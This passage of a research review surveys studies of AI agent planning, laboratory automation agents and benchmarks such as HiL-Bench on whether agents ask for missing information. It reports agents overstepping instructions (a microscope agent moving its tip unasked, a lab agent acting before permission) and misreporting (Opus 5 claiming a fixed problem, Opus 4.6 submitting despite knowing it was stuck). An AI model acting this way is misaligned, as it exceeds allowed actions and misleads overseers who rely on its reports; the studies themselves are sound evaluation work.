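With Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, successful runs followed the plan more closely than failed ones, perhaps partly because runs that go wrong early never reach the later phases. GPT-5 mini kept closer to the plan on hard problems than on easy ones, where it often skipped the test to reproduce the issue and went straight to the fix. Its failed runs followed the plan slightly more closely than its successful ones, though the difference could be due to chance. A supervisor who stopped GPT-5 mini every time it skipped a phase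 would often interrupt good work.

Following the plan sometimes hurt performance. Every model solved fewer problems overall when Liu and colleagues removed the plan, but each also solved some that it had failed with the plan. Many of these successes were luck, and only 4 to 16 per model were consistent across repeated runs. In those cases, the agent with the plan had written a faulty test to reproduce the bug and then kept changing the code to satisfy it, while the agent without the plan skipped the test and fixed the bug. Liu and colleagues warn that the model may have seen the solutions in training.

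Removing one useful phase from the plan often hurt performance more than removing the whole plan, apparently because the models skipped something they would otherwise have done from habit. Repeating the standard plan every five steps raised success for all four models. Such reminders enforce the plan only mildly, since they counter forgetting but still let the agent deviate when it has a reason.

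### The case for a simple loop

Fan and colleagues tested whether a plan helps at all when the loop stays the same. In one version, the model wrote a plan at the start, the harness showed it the plan again on every turn, and the model could update it at any time. The other version had no plan. These are the results on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model | Solved without a plan | Solved with a plan | Cost per task without | Cost per task with |
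|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

The plan nearly doubled the weakest model's success rate and made no reliable difference to the accuracy of the others. The 30B model ended 68.6% of its runs before changing any code when it had no plan, compared with 27.8% when it had one. The two strongest models could already proceed without a plan, and for them it mainly reduced repeated checking after the fix, which cut the cost by about 30%.

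Other comparisons give similar results. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, cites a score of about 74% on SWE-bench Verified for Mini-SWE-Agent, whose harness is deliberately minimal. It hypothesizes that a strong model may need very little harness for such tasks. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests based on scientific work, Claude Opus 4.7 did better in a minimalist harness than in two feature-rich ones, Hermes Agent (64.6%) and Claude Code (62.2%). With the weaker MiniMax-M2.7, all the harnesses scored between 56.1% and 58.1%. These comparisons involve whole harnesses, so the lack of an enforced plan is only one possible explanation.

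*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) recommends that a robot's model make exactly one tool call per turn, because the consequences of physical actions are hard to predict.

If strong models plan well without help, developers might focus on training instead. *DCAS* (2026) argues that planning should move from the harness into the model. It suggests that a model trained in one harness learns that harness's planning habits, which then work poorly in another. Liu and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from their runs. They want training to teach models to follow whatever plan they receive, because habits learned for one kind of task interfere with new instructions. Their aim is more useful to a person who wants to direct an agent by editing its plan.

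The best evidence against the simple ReAct loop comes from Starace's (2026) *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, which tested five frontier models on questions that require web searches, files and calculations. Each model worked in three setups: a ReAct loop, a harness that wrote a plan and passed it to a fresh prompt for execution, and a harness with separate planner, actor and rater roles. On the harder of two levels, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% when it planned first and about 69% with ReAct. GPT-5.5's three scores were within about 6 points of each other.

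Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with the three roles and 56% with ReAct, excluding runs that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's web-fetching service. Counting those runs as wrong answers shrinks the gap from 28 points to 14. Excluding them may inflate the planning harnesses' scores, since questions that require fetching a web page may be harder than average.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Among the Claude models, this held for the easier questions but not the harder ones. Planning first also did not make up for a model being weak. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 22.6% on the easier questions when it planned first, about half of its best result.

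Two features of the test favoured the planning harnesses. The ReAct loop had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. Starace also switched off the models' extended reasoning to save money. A model that can reason at length before acting can plan as it does so. Without that reasoning, a separate planning stage may have been the models' main chance to think ahead. Measuring how much a frontier model gains from separate planning would require a comparison with reasoning switched on and the same tools throughout.

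Coding also suits a simple loop unusually well because an agent can run tests to see whether its change works. An agent diagnosing a failure can't try repairs on a live service as freely. In diagnosis, even Gemini 3 Flash, which did well in a plain loop, gained 20 points when code controlled the investigation.

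## Laboratory agents: odd measurements and unstated instrument settings

A coding agent can easily rerun its tests, but a laboratory agent may use up a sample with each attempt. Laboratory results are also harder to interpret. If an instrument detects no product, the reaction may have failed, the robot may have drawn up air instead of liquid, or someone may have chosen the wrong setting. The control software may mark the step as completed in all three cases.

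### Compiled and interpreted experiments

The review *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from programming languages to distinguish compiled from interpreted automation. In compiled automation, a person or a model writes the whole protocol in a formal language, and software checks it and translates it into instructions that the equipment then carries out. In interpreted automation, a model sends the equipment one step at a time, reads the result and chooses the next step.

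Interpreted experiments and compiled protocols correspond closely to reactive and global planning. An interpreted experiment is a ReAct loop with laboratory equipment as its tools. A compiled protocol is a plan for the whole task that, unlike ReWOO's plans, is formally checked. The check can catch an instruction to add 1,000 millilitres of solvent to a 100-millilitre flask before the protocol runs.

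The review's example of an interpreted task is "titrate the solution until it turns purple". The model adds a little liquid, reads a colour sensor and repeats. Alampara and colleagues consider this kind of branching impossible in a precompiled protocol. That seems too strong, since compiled programs often contain loops and conditions. But a compiled protocol has no response to something its author didn't foresee, such as the solution turning green.

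Hybrid systems fix the protocol for each run and let the model change it between runs. The review's example is ORGANA, a robotic chemistry assistant that asks the user to clarify ambiguous requests and checks the protocol before starting. If a solution doesn't change colour as expected, ORGANA can revise the plan or alert the user.

The review concludes that interpreted systems "require frequent human intervention despite autonomy claims". It gives no count of interventions, and its main examples, Coscientist and ChemCrow, ran on GPT-4, so this conclusion may be too harsh for current models. It also lists recovery from failed experiments as an unsolved problem. Compiled systems also need people, but earlier, to translate the procedure into a formal language. Alampara and colleagues think this often takes more effort than the automation saves for typical laboratory work.

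### Settings that nobody stated

Language models can now do much of that formal writing. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) describes an agent that turns a plain-English request into a protocol for EOS, a program that coordinates laboratory instruments and robots. The agent reads the specifications of the available equipment, writes the protocol, sends it to a validator and corrects any errors the validator finds. It must get the user's approval before running an experiment or changing anything in the laboratory.

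Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the agent on simulated laboratories, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. In a colour-mixing laboratory, it wrote a correct protocol on the first attempt in 63 of 65 trials. One of the two failed protocols was missing a line of code, and the other mixed the colours without first fetching a beaker.

The main source of error was that the agent made assumptions when it should have asked. In a protocol for weighing a vial, for example, it assumed that the balance didn't need zeroing. If the empty balance reads 0.3 grams, every vial will read 0.3 grams too heavy, but the readings will be consistent with each other and the run will finish without reporting an error. The validator can't catch this, because a protocol without a zeroing step is still valid. Replanning after an unexpected result won't help either, because the readings look normal.

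The assumption about zeroing can also easily go unnoticed in a success rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that the agent wrote correct vial-weighing protocols in ten out of ten trials, so either their scoring allowed the assumption or the agent made it in a trial outside those ten.

A request to optimise crystallisation in a drug-purification laboratory left out more details. The agent correctly reproduced the general sequence of 15 tasks, but it optimised only yield, while the laboratory's own procedure also optimised purity and impurity removal. It also varied the shaking speed, which the laboratory keeps constant. The researchers had to find and correct these differences afterwards.

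They then let the agent ask up to ten questions. It asked what to optimise, which the request hadn't specified. In several trials it also pointed out that one calibration phase was slow and asked whether to move it into a separate protocol to avoid repeating it every time. So the agent could recognise at least some of the gaps it had been filling with guesses. The researchers don't report how often it asked when it should have, which benchmarks of question-asking measure.

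The crystallisation protocol took at least 140 clicks and keystrokes with the agent, including answers to the agent's questions, compared with about 3,800 by hand. Both figures are calculated minimums for a user who makes no mistakes, and they exclude the work of checking the finished protocol for missing steps.

### Self-correction and expert review

A model might catch some of these mistakes by reviewing its own protocol. Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AutoLabs* with a system that turns a chemist's description of an experiment into instructions for a liquid-handling robot. They added automatic checks after finding that the model could forget its instructions during long conversations.

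The checks are either guided or unguided. Guided checks look for one common error at a time, such as the wrong set of vials. In an unguided check, the model gets its instructions, the whole conversation and the finished steps, and looks for any mistake. It can revise the steps up to five times.

Panapitiya and colleagues compared 20 versions of the system on five experiments, judging them against procedures written by people. They also varied whether the system worked alone, with a non-expert or with an expert. The model's ability to reason mattered most. On complex tasks, versions with a reasoning model had errors in chemical amounts over 85% smaller than versions without one. With reasoning, several specialised agents and self-checks, the system scored above 0.89 on difficult syntheses, where 1 means nothing was wrong or missing. The models were GPT-4o and o3-mini, so current models would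 probably do better.

But even a better model can check its work only against what is already in the prompt, which is the main limit of self-correction. If the chemist doesn't mention that a chemical is 90% pure and the agent assumes it is 100% pure, the calculations can all be consistent with each other and still give the wrong amounts. An expert reviewer may know the purity at which that chemical is usually sold. A non-expert could read the purity off the bottle, but may not realise that it matters.

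AutoLabs therefore has users confirm details such as purity and concentration, and choose options such as the size of the pipette tip. A person also has to verify the protocol before the robot runs it. Self-correction can reduce the number of mistakes that person has to find, but it can't replace their knowledge of the laboratory.

### Reading the instrument

Some of the best evidence on interpreted systems comes from an atomic force microscope, which maps a surface by moving a tiny tip across it. *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy* (2025) describes AILA, an agent built by Mandal, Soni and colleagues to operate one. AILA writes code for each stage of an experiment, runs it on the real microscope and analyses the images. The researchers gave it 100 tasks, three times each, with four models that are now old: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and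 Llama 3.3.

GPT-4o did best but failed in 29% of runs. In most of these failures (21.7% of all runs), it couldn't produce working code. The harness returned errors to the model and ended the run after 20 failed attempts to fix them. These were failures in turning a plan into commands, and they were at least easy to see.

In another 5.7% of runs, about 17 in all, GPT-4o departed from its instructions, which Mandal and colleagues call "sleepwalking". In one case, the agent was told only to change the cantilever, the small arm that carries the tip, but it also moved the tip, which was potentially risky. In another, it was supposed to capture an image and calculate the friction, but it took additional steps. Sometimes the final result was still correct, so checking only the result would have missed the problem. The researchers found these cases when they examined the runs. Preventing the tip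 movement would have required human approval beforehand or close supervision.

In response, they withheld the documentation for critical operations, such as aligning the laser, and left those to trained people. This wouldn't necessarily have prevented the tip movement, because they classed controlling the tip as a general operation. They also considered having a person review risky actions but decided against it because the agent would often have to wait.

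AILA handled one kind of poor measurement well. When the microscope's settings are right, scanning a line forwards and backwards gives nearly the same profile. A person loaded the calibration sample and asked AILA to tune the settings. AILA did the rest, comparing the two directions and trying new values over 15 rounds of three images each. The similarity started between 0.39 and 0.77 and rose above 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. This worked because the microscope provides a numerical sign of a bad image, which many experiments don't.

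Where there is no such number, a model can look at the plot. *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes k-agents, a system that did this in experiments on a quantum processor and also ran on GPT-4o. The system combines whole-task and step-by-step planning. A model first divides a written laboratory procedure into stages, each with a rule in ordinary language for choosing the next stage. After each measurement, an inspection agent examines the plot and reports whether the measurement worked.

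The researchers deliberately misadjusted one qubit, the processor's basic unit of information, and had the system recalibrate it. The first measurement captured too few oscillations to estimate the qubit's frequency. The system detected this and took a longer measurement, and the remaining steps passed. If a step keeps failing, the system goes back to the previous stage.

Nobody had to step in during this calibration, but people had done much of the work beforehand by writing the procedure and describing what a successful plot looks like. Adding example plots made the inspection considerably more accurate. The only way to intervene was to stop the whole program. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that failures matter less in their laboratory than in most, because a failed measurement on a quantum processor does little harm and the agent can try again.

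### Robots that choose wrongly and robots that drop things

A robot can fail a task by choosing the wrong action or by carrying out the right one badly. *Labference* (2026), a set of simulated laboratory tasks, scores the choice and the execution separately. In the first task with reported results, a balance holds an unknown sample, and the robot must add a 10, 20, 50 or 100 gram weight to reach a target.

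| System | Trials | Chose the right weight | Completed the task | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 50 | 20% | 16% | 136 seconds |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 50 | 18% | 8% | 87 seconds |
| GPT-driven control | 10 | 100% | 80% | About 30 minutes of computation and 50 seconds of movement |

The first two systems are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. They did no better than picking a weight at random, which would be right 25% of the time. With 170 grams on the balance and a target of 180, π0.5 successfully placed the 100 gram weight on the pan. The error was in choosing the weight, so practice at grasping wouldn't fix it.

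The GPT-driven system, by contrast, chose correctly every time but completed only eight of its ten trials. In the failed trials, weights slipped or fell. The system evidently noticed, because it tried to pick them up again, but *Labference* doesn't yet count how often such attempts succeeded. The simulation also pauses while the model computes. In a real laboratory, half an hour of computation could be too long for a reaction already under way. The trials weren't matched, so the table is better for identifying each system's weakness than for ranking the systems.

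Labference also includes a more direct test of adaptation, though it has no results so far. A robot loads two tubes of equal mass into a centrifuge with 12 slots, numbered from 0. The tubes must sit opposite each other, so if the first is in slot j, the second belongs in slot

(j + 6) mod 12.

If the robot plans to use slots 1 and 7 but the first tube ends up in slot 2, the second tube belongs in slot 8. The test includes one case where the first tube lands in slot 1 and another where it lands in slot 2, and a robot gets credit only if it chooses correctly in both. A robot that always follows the original plan would be right half the time but get no credit.

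The designers also plan to restart robots from the same point and give them one kind of help at a time: the correct reading, the correct choice, the object's exact position, or a reliable controller for the movement. Measuring how much each kind helps would show what a human helper should provide, which counting interventions can't show.

For now, the best counts of physical recovery come from simulated LEGO assembly. In *Words to World*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined ten cases for each of two current models, looking for bricks that had slipped, fallen or turned over. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, recovered in four cases, noticed the problem but didn't fix it in one, and missed or misread it in one. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, recovered in five, noticed the problem but didn't fix it in four, and missed or misread it in two. The counts for Claude Opus 5 add up to 11,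 so at least one case may have been counted twice.

In one successful recovery, a supporting brick fell off the platform, and GPT-6 Astra retrieved it, adjusted the spacing and continued. In one failure, the supporting bricks had moved about seven centimetres, and Opus 5 planned to put the next brick where they used to be. Opus 5 reported that the problem was fixed, so a person reading its report would have had no reason to step in.

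Dai and colleagues found that the models couldn't see misalignments of a few millimetres even with several camera views, so some failures that look like bad planning probably began with perception errors. The harness also affected scores. In a simulated biology laboratory, where the agent has to pipette, dilute and measure, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8% in Codex and 59.0% in another harness, Pi.

### An agent with limited permissions

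In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) gave an agent limited control over measurements on a real liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument, which separates a mixture into its components and measures the masses of their molecules. They wanted to find out which oxidant produced the most of a particular dye. The agent proposed the experiment and chemists reviewed it. People then prepared 28 small wells, with six oxidant systems at four strengths each and four controls.

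Before the main campaign, the agent drafted limits on the method, the wells and the number of injections (measurements of a single sample), and a researcher approved them. The researcher also had to switch on the agent's ability to act. After that, it could choose and submit measurements without asking each time. Its longest stretch without a message from the researcher lasted almost eight and a half hours, during which it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

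| What happened | Who or what noticed | What the agent did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wells gave no usable data | The agent | Flagged them as possible failed sample transfers and measured one again | Confirmed the diagnosis and asked for both to be measured again |
| In the weakest wells, the signal didn't fully match the dye | The agent | Identified an impurity and reported the amounts as upper limits | Three chemists reviewed its identification of the dye |
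| The agent tried to use the instrument before it had permission | The software | Posted a request in the shared project room | Switched on its ability to act |
| Another session was using the instrument | The software | Submitted the wells again, one by one | No action reported |

The agent correctly identified the failed transfers as a hardware problem, but this didn't save the samples. When the researcher asked for both wells to be run again, the agent resubmitted only one, and the software rejected it because someone was operating the instrument directly. There is no record of another attempt on the second well. The campaign produced usable data from 26 of the 28 wells.

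The software refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. Eight of these involved duplicates: wells already waiting, repeated identical calls, or a campaign that already existed. No request used an unapproved method. The software's checks prevented wasted work, but the campaign hardly tested whether they would stop a dangerous decision. They control only access to the instrument and don't assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous. Liu and colleagues didn't test the emergency stop during the campaign.

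A researcher made the largest departure from the approved limits. About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 injections, the researcher decided to have every well measured and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign's record, bypassing the approval step. The agent stayed within the new limit. People often change their minds once work has started, and they are more likely to bypass a permission system that doesn't let them amend what they approved.

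The agent also never had to choose which wells to skip, because it measured them all. To test how well it could choose, the researchers used Claude Opus 5 and replayed the stored results in 23 simulated campaigns with different injection limits. With a limit of eight or more, the agent always identified the best well. It typically measured that well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. The researchers didn't compare the agent with a conventional optimisation program, which would be a harder test.

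The limit also affected how the agent searched. In the one simulated campaign that allowed all 28 injections, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well only on the 21st. A researcher who sets a generous limit to avoid being interrupted may therefore get a slower search, unless they also tell the agent to prioritize finding the best condition quickly.

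## HiL-Bench: do agents notice that information is missing?

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* tests how often agents guess when they should ask, as the laboratory agent did about zeroing the balance. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues removed necessary facts from 300 tasks, half of them coding and half database queries. Their employer, Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, released the benchmark in April 2026.

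The tasks come from two older benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro tasks require changes to large software projects, and BIRD tasks require queries in the database language SQL. Annotators put three to five blockers into each task, 1,131 in all. A blocker is a problem with the instructions that the agent can resolve only by asking a person. Missing information makes up 42% of them. For example, one task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for "countries in the Middle East", a region people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names schools in the south.

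The agent has a tool called ask_human and is told to use it for anything it can't work out from its surroundings. Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, plays the person and compares each question with a list of the task's blockers. If the question targets one of them, the agent gets the exact answer. Otherwise it gets "irrelevant question". For example, an agent that asks how many seconds a quick pit stop may take would get the threshold, but one that asks whether there is anything else to know would not.

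### Scoring the questions

Elfeki and colleagues score questions in two ways. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker. Recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%, which would reward the agent for asking its user too many questions. An agent that asks one question about the same task, and finds a blocker with it, has 100% precision but 20% recall, so its Ask-F1 is 33%.

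The table shows the main results as percentages. A model passes a task if at least one of three runs produces a correct solution.

| Model | Passed with all information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
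| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| **Coding tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |

With all the information, the models passed 86–91% of the database tasks and 67–85% of the coding tasks. When they had to decide what to ask, the best results were 39.3% and 9.4%. (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench*, a blog post about the work, give 38% and 12%, apparently from another version of the results.)

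Part of this fall occurs because an agent needs the answer to every blocker, so it can find most of them and still fail most of the tasks. A database task has about four blockers. If Opus 4.6 had an independent 61% chance of finding each one, it would find all four in about 14% of runs, and would do so at least once in three runs on 36% of tasks, which is close to its actual 39.3%.

GPT-5.4 doesn't fit this pattern. The same calculation gives an expected pass rate below 1% on the database tasks, but the model passed 17.3% of them. Its useful questions were probably concentrated in a few tasks.

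The models found fewer blockers in coding tasks than in database tasks, except for the two GPT models, which found few in either. Elfeki and colleagues think that models know so much about common programming practice that they fill a gap with the usual solution without noticing it. A model is less likely to assume it already knows how a school database defines "overcrowded".

### Three ways of not getting the answer

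Elfeki and colleagues had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed runs, and the model families failed in different ways.

The GPT models rarely noticed missing information, so giving them access to a person made little difference. They asked only one or two questions per task and built their solutions on wrong assumptions. When a task called for mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for badges of any kind. In another run, it used a database column that its notes described as nonexistent.

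Opus 4.6 explored much more and noticed more gaps, but didn't always act on them. Elfeki and colleagues report that in 9 of 20 "alignment" failures on database tasks (45%), where an agent pursues the wrong goal or makes something up, Opus recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Opus had nobody to ask in those runs because they didn't include ask_human, but the share was similar when the tool was available (8 of 20, or 40%). Both samples are small, so the evidence is limited. In coding, the problem was instead irrelevant questions, which made up about three quarters of the nearly five Opus asked per task.

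Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most questions on database tasks, between six and seven on average. It found almost as many blockers as Opus there, but nearly two thirds of its questions were too broad or missed the point. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) offers a likely reason for such questions, arguing that models fall back on generic, safe questions when their training doesn't reward them for reducing uncertainty.

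These patterns call for different kinds of supervision. If an agent writes that it is stuck, a harness could detect this and pause the run until a person answers. If an agent doesn't notice that it has made a wrong assumption, there is no such signal to detect, so someone has to check the agent's assumptions.

### Questions that arise only during the work

The most important result for planning comes from a smaller test in which Elfeki and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the descriptions of the database tasks and the ask_human tool, but no way to inspect the database, run queries or read the notes on business rules. It found 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it could explore.

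One of the benchmark's tasks shows why. It refers to an "overall" rating, and the database has seven columns with similar labels. Before seeing the columns, an agent has no particular reason to think "overall rating" is unclear. It has just as much reason to ask about every other term in the request, and the database explains most of those. Asking about everything in advance might raise recall, but many of the questions would be needless.

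A global plan has the same limitation, because its questions can depend only on the goal and what the agent sees at the start. A question about seven similar columns, for example, depends on something the agent sees later. The plan can include a step such as "ask about anything unclear", but the model still has to work out what to ask during the task. Contradictions are a partial exception, and recall fell least for them, because the conflicting statements often both appear in the task description.

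This doesn't rule out global planning. An agent could first explore the database without changing anything, ask its questions, and then write the plan. That would probably catch many of the database blockers, but it would be less likely to catch a gap that appears only when a program runs, such as what the program should return when it can't read its input. The test also covers one model and one kind of task, and a model more inclined to ask might have found more than 11% from the description alone.

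*RepoMAS* (2026), which describes a system of several cooperating agents, tracks when the system first identifies requirements that the initial request left out. The system made 82.9% of these discoveries during execution in question-answering tasks and 46.2% in mathematics, where the rest came from a checker that recomputed results along the way. But these percentages exclude anything the system identified before execution began, so they don't show how many missing requirements could have been found through good initial planning.

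*HiL-Dynamics*, a follow-up study from May 2026 by Trinh, Luu and colleagues, ran the benchmark's tasks in commercial products such as Claude Code and Codex. It found that agents made little use of the products' own question tools, in some cases because the harness strongly discouraged or prevented questions during implementation. Such a rule protects users from interruptions, but it limits questions to the planning stage, when the agent knows least about what to ask.

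### What the gap measures

The gap between the two pass rates is large partly because of how Elfeki and colleagues chose the tasks. They kept a task only if models passed it no more than 5% of the time without asking and at least one model did well when given every answer. They also rejected blockers that an experienced developer could guess, such as how many times to retry a failed connection. These rules ensure that agents that don't ask score near zero, so those scores aren't a finding about agents.

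Ordinary work includes many gaps where a guess is good enough. If the room-booking agent has to choose between two guest lists, for example, even a random choice is right half the time. HiL-Bench measures how well agents ask when they must, but it can't show how often real tasks need a question. Records of real use are more informative about that. Reviewers checked every task for realism in five or six rounds, so each blocker is plausible on its own, but this doesn't establish whether people often give instructions with four such blockers at once.

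The simulated person is also stricter than most colleagues. A colleague might respond to a vague question by asking what it means or mentioning something useful, but the simulated person tells the agent only that the question was irrelevant. If a question covers two blockers, the simulated person gives the answer to at most one. In a check against human judgments, it recognised only 91% of valid questions. These limits probably make Gemini's broad questions look less useful than they would be in an office.

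In other respects, the simulated person is unusually helpful, since it answers at once, always knows the exact answer and never tires of questions. The benchmark also treats every blocker as equally serious, whereas *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that answers mainly help agents complete tasks and do much less to stop them breaking constraints.

### Training a model to ask

Elfeki and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, a mid-sized open model, to ask better questions. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks. A question earned 0.3 points if it targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 if it was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of a run, the model also received a reward equal to the share of blockers it had found. For example, if a task had four blockers and the model asked three questions that each found a different one, plus two irrelevant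 questions, it would earn 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.75, or 1.45 points.

These are the results on 30 new tasks of each kind, in per cent:

| Tasks | Ask-F1 before | Ask-F1 after | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 18 | 46 | 11 | 24 |
| Coding | 4 | 21 | 1 | 7 |

The training also carried over between domains. The version trained only on coding reached an Ask-F1 of about 30% on database tasks, and the version trained only on databases reached about 12% on coding. Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone.

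Some of the improvement has a simpler explanation. Every training task had at least three blockers, so a model could do better by learning that questions usually help. With four blockers, finding a new one earned 0.55 points and a wasted question lost 0.1, so asking raised the expected reward whenever the chance of success was above about 15%. At that rate, the model would waste five or six questions for each useful one, which few users would put up with. Precision improved as well as recall, so the model didn't merely ask more. But it never faced a task with complete instructions, where it should ask nothing. The gains in tasks passed are also small in absolute terms, equivalent to about four more database tasks and two more coding tasks.

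Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained on both clear and ambiguous questions. In one of theirs, the user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward" and the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. They reward a clarification question by how much the user's reply improves a fixed model's prediction of the correct answer:

gain = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply).

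If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. A second reward covers the decision to ask. The model gains 0.3 points if it asks when the question is ambiguous. It loses 0.3 if it fails to ask when the question is ambiguous, or if it asks when the question is clear.

Before this training, the small model Qwen2.5-7B, given a ReAct prompt, asked for clarification less often when a question was ambiguous (about 33% of the time) than when it was clear (41%). Afterwards it asked about 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones, and its answers were far more accurate. But even a modest rate of needless requests causes many interruptions when most instructions are clear. Only 16% of the questions in this set are ambiguous, so out of 1,000 questions, the trained model would ask for clarification on about 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones, and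 around 60% of its requests would be unnecessary.

Two papers from October 2026 extend this work. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in a set called IN3, and correctly decided whether to ask in about 84% of all cases, vague or clear. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants with simulated users who answer only a limited number of questions, and doesn't tell the assistants the limit. It then tests the assistants with real people, who write their own requests and stop when they like. This reflects the burden of a question more realistically than a fixed penalty of 0.1 points.

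### Newer models and stronger instructions

Models released since the spring do much better on HiL-Bench. These are some of the results, as of 5 December 2026, from the leaderboard that accompanies Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. All the models ran in SWE-agent, the harness used in the original experiments. The scores are unlabelled, but they are consistent with the share of the 300 tasks each model passed.

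| Model | Original result | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | Not tested | 79.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not tested | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | 76.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not tested | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | 59.0% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Not tested | 50.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 9.7% |

The margins of error are four to six points, so the top three are effectively tied. The scores of Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also rose by about 15 points, though neither is a new model, and Scale Labs gives no reason. The score of GPT-5.4, which seldom asks questions, hardly changed. The simulated person may now accept more questions, which would help only the models that ask them. It is therefore fairest to compare scores within the leaderboard, where Fable 5.2 passed twice as many tasks as Opus 4.6.

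A pass still requires only one success in three attempts, while a user normally runs a task once. If the three attempts were independent, a score of 79.7% would correspond to about 41% per attempt. With nearly four blockers per task, an agent could reach that 41% by finding about 79% of the blockers. This rough estimate suggests that even the best model may miss about one blocker in five on a single run.

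Better instructions can also make older models ask more. Trinh and colleagues gave the commercial harnesses the ask_human tool and detailed guidance on when to use it. In Codex, telling GPT-5.5 that it must ask or it would fail raised its pass rate from 7% to 53% and its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. In Claude Code, the best instructions raised Opus 4.7's pass rate only from 3% to 15%. Opus responded better when the researchers no longer let it skip questions whose answers it believed were in the code.

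That instruction suits HiL-Bench, where the answer to a blocker is never in the code. In ordinary work, an agent can often find the answer itself. If it were not allowed to infer anything, it would ask the manager which room is "the usual room" even when the calendar already shows it.

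## AM-Bench and question timing: which gaps do damage and when an answer still helps

HiL-Bench counts every blocker equally, but some gaps stop the agent, some slow it down, and some let it finish the task while breaking a rule. *AM-Bench*, from October 2026, separates these effects by removing different kinds of information from the same task. It has 48 tasks, such as setting file permissions, transcribing audio and summarising access logs, each in one complete version and six underspecified ones. The researchers ran every version three times with every combination of five models and four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

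### Goals, context and constraints

A goal gap leaves the intended result unspecified. One complete request is to count the lines in a file and submit the number. The ambiguous version asks for "a suitable summary" of the file. The version with the goal missing gives the file's location and a list of things the agent must not do, but no task.

A context gap concerns the inputs and practical details. In a sales-report task, the complete request names the tool that holds the authoritative data and includes instructions for submitting the result. The ambiguous version refers only to "available task sources", and the missing version omits both the guidance on sources and the submission instructions. Both versions still specify that the agent has to produce a sales summary and a Word report.

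A constraint gap is missing or ambiguous information about what the agent may do while carrying out a task. In a scheduling task, the agent must find three meeting slots and draft an invitation. The complete request forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these contain private data and credentials. In the ambiguous version, the request forbids only "clearly credential-bearing or secret material", and the tool descriptions present the profiles and packets as part of the final submission. The third version omits the prohibition.

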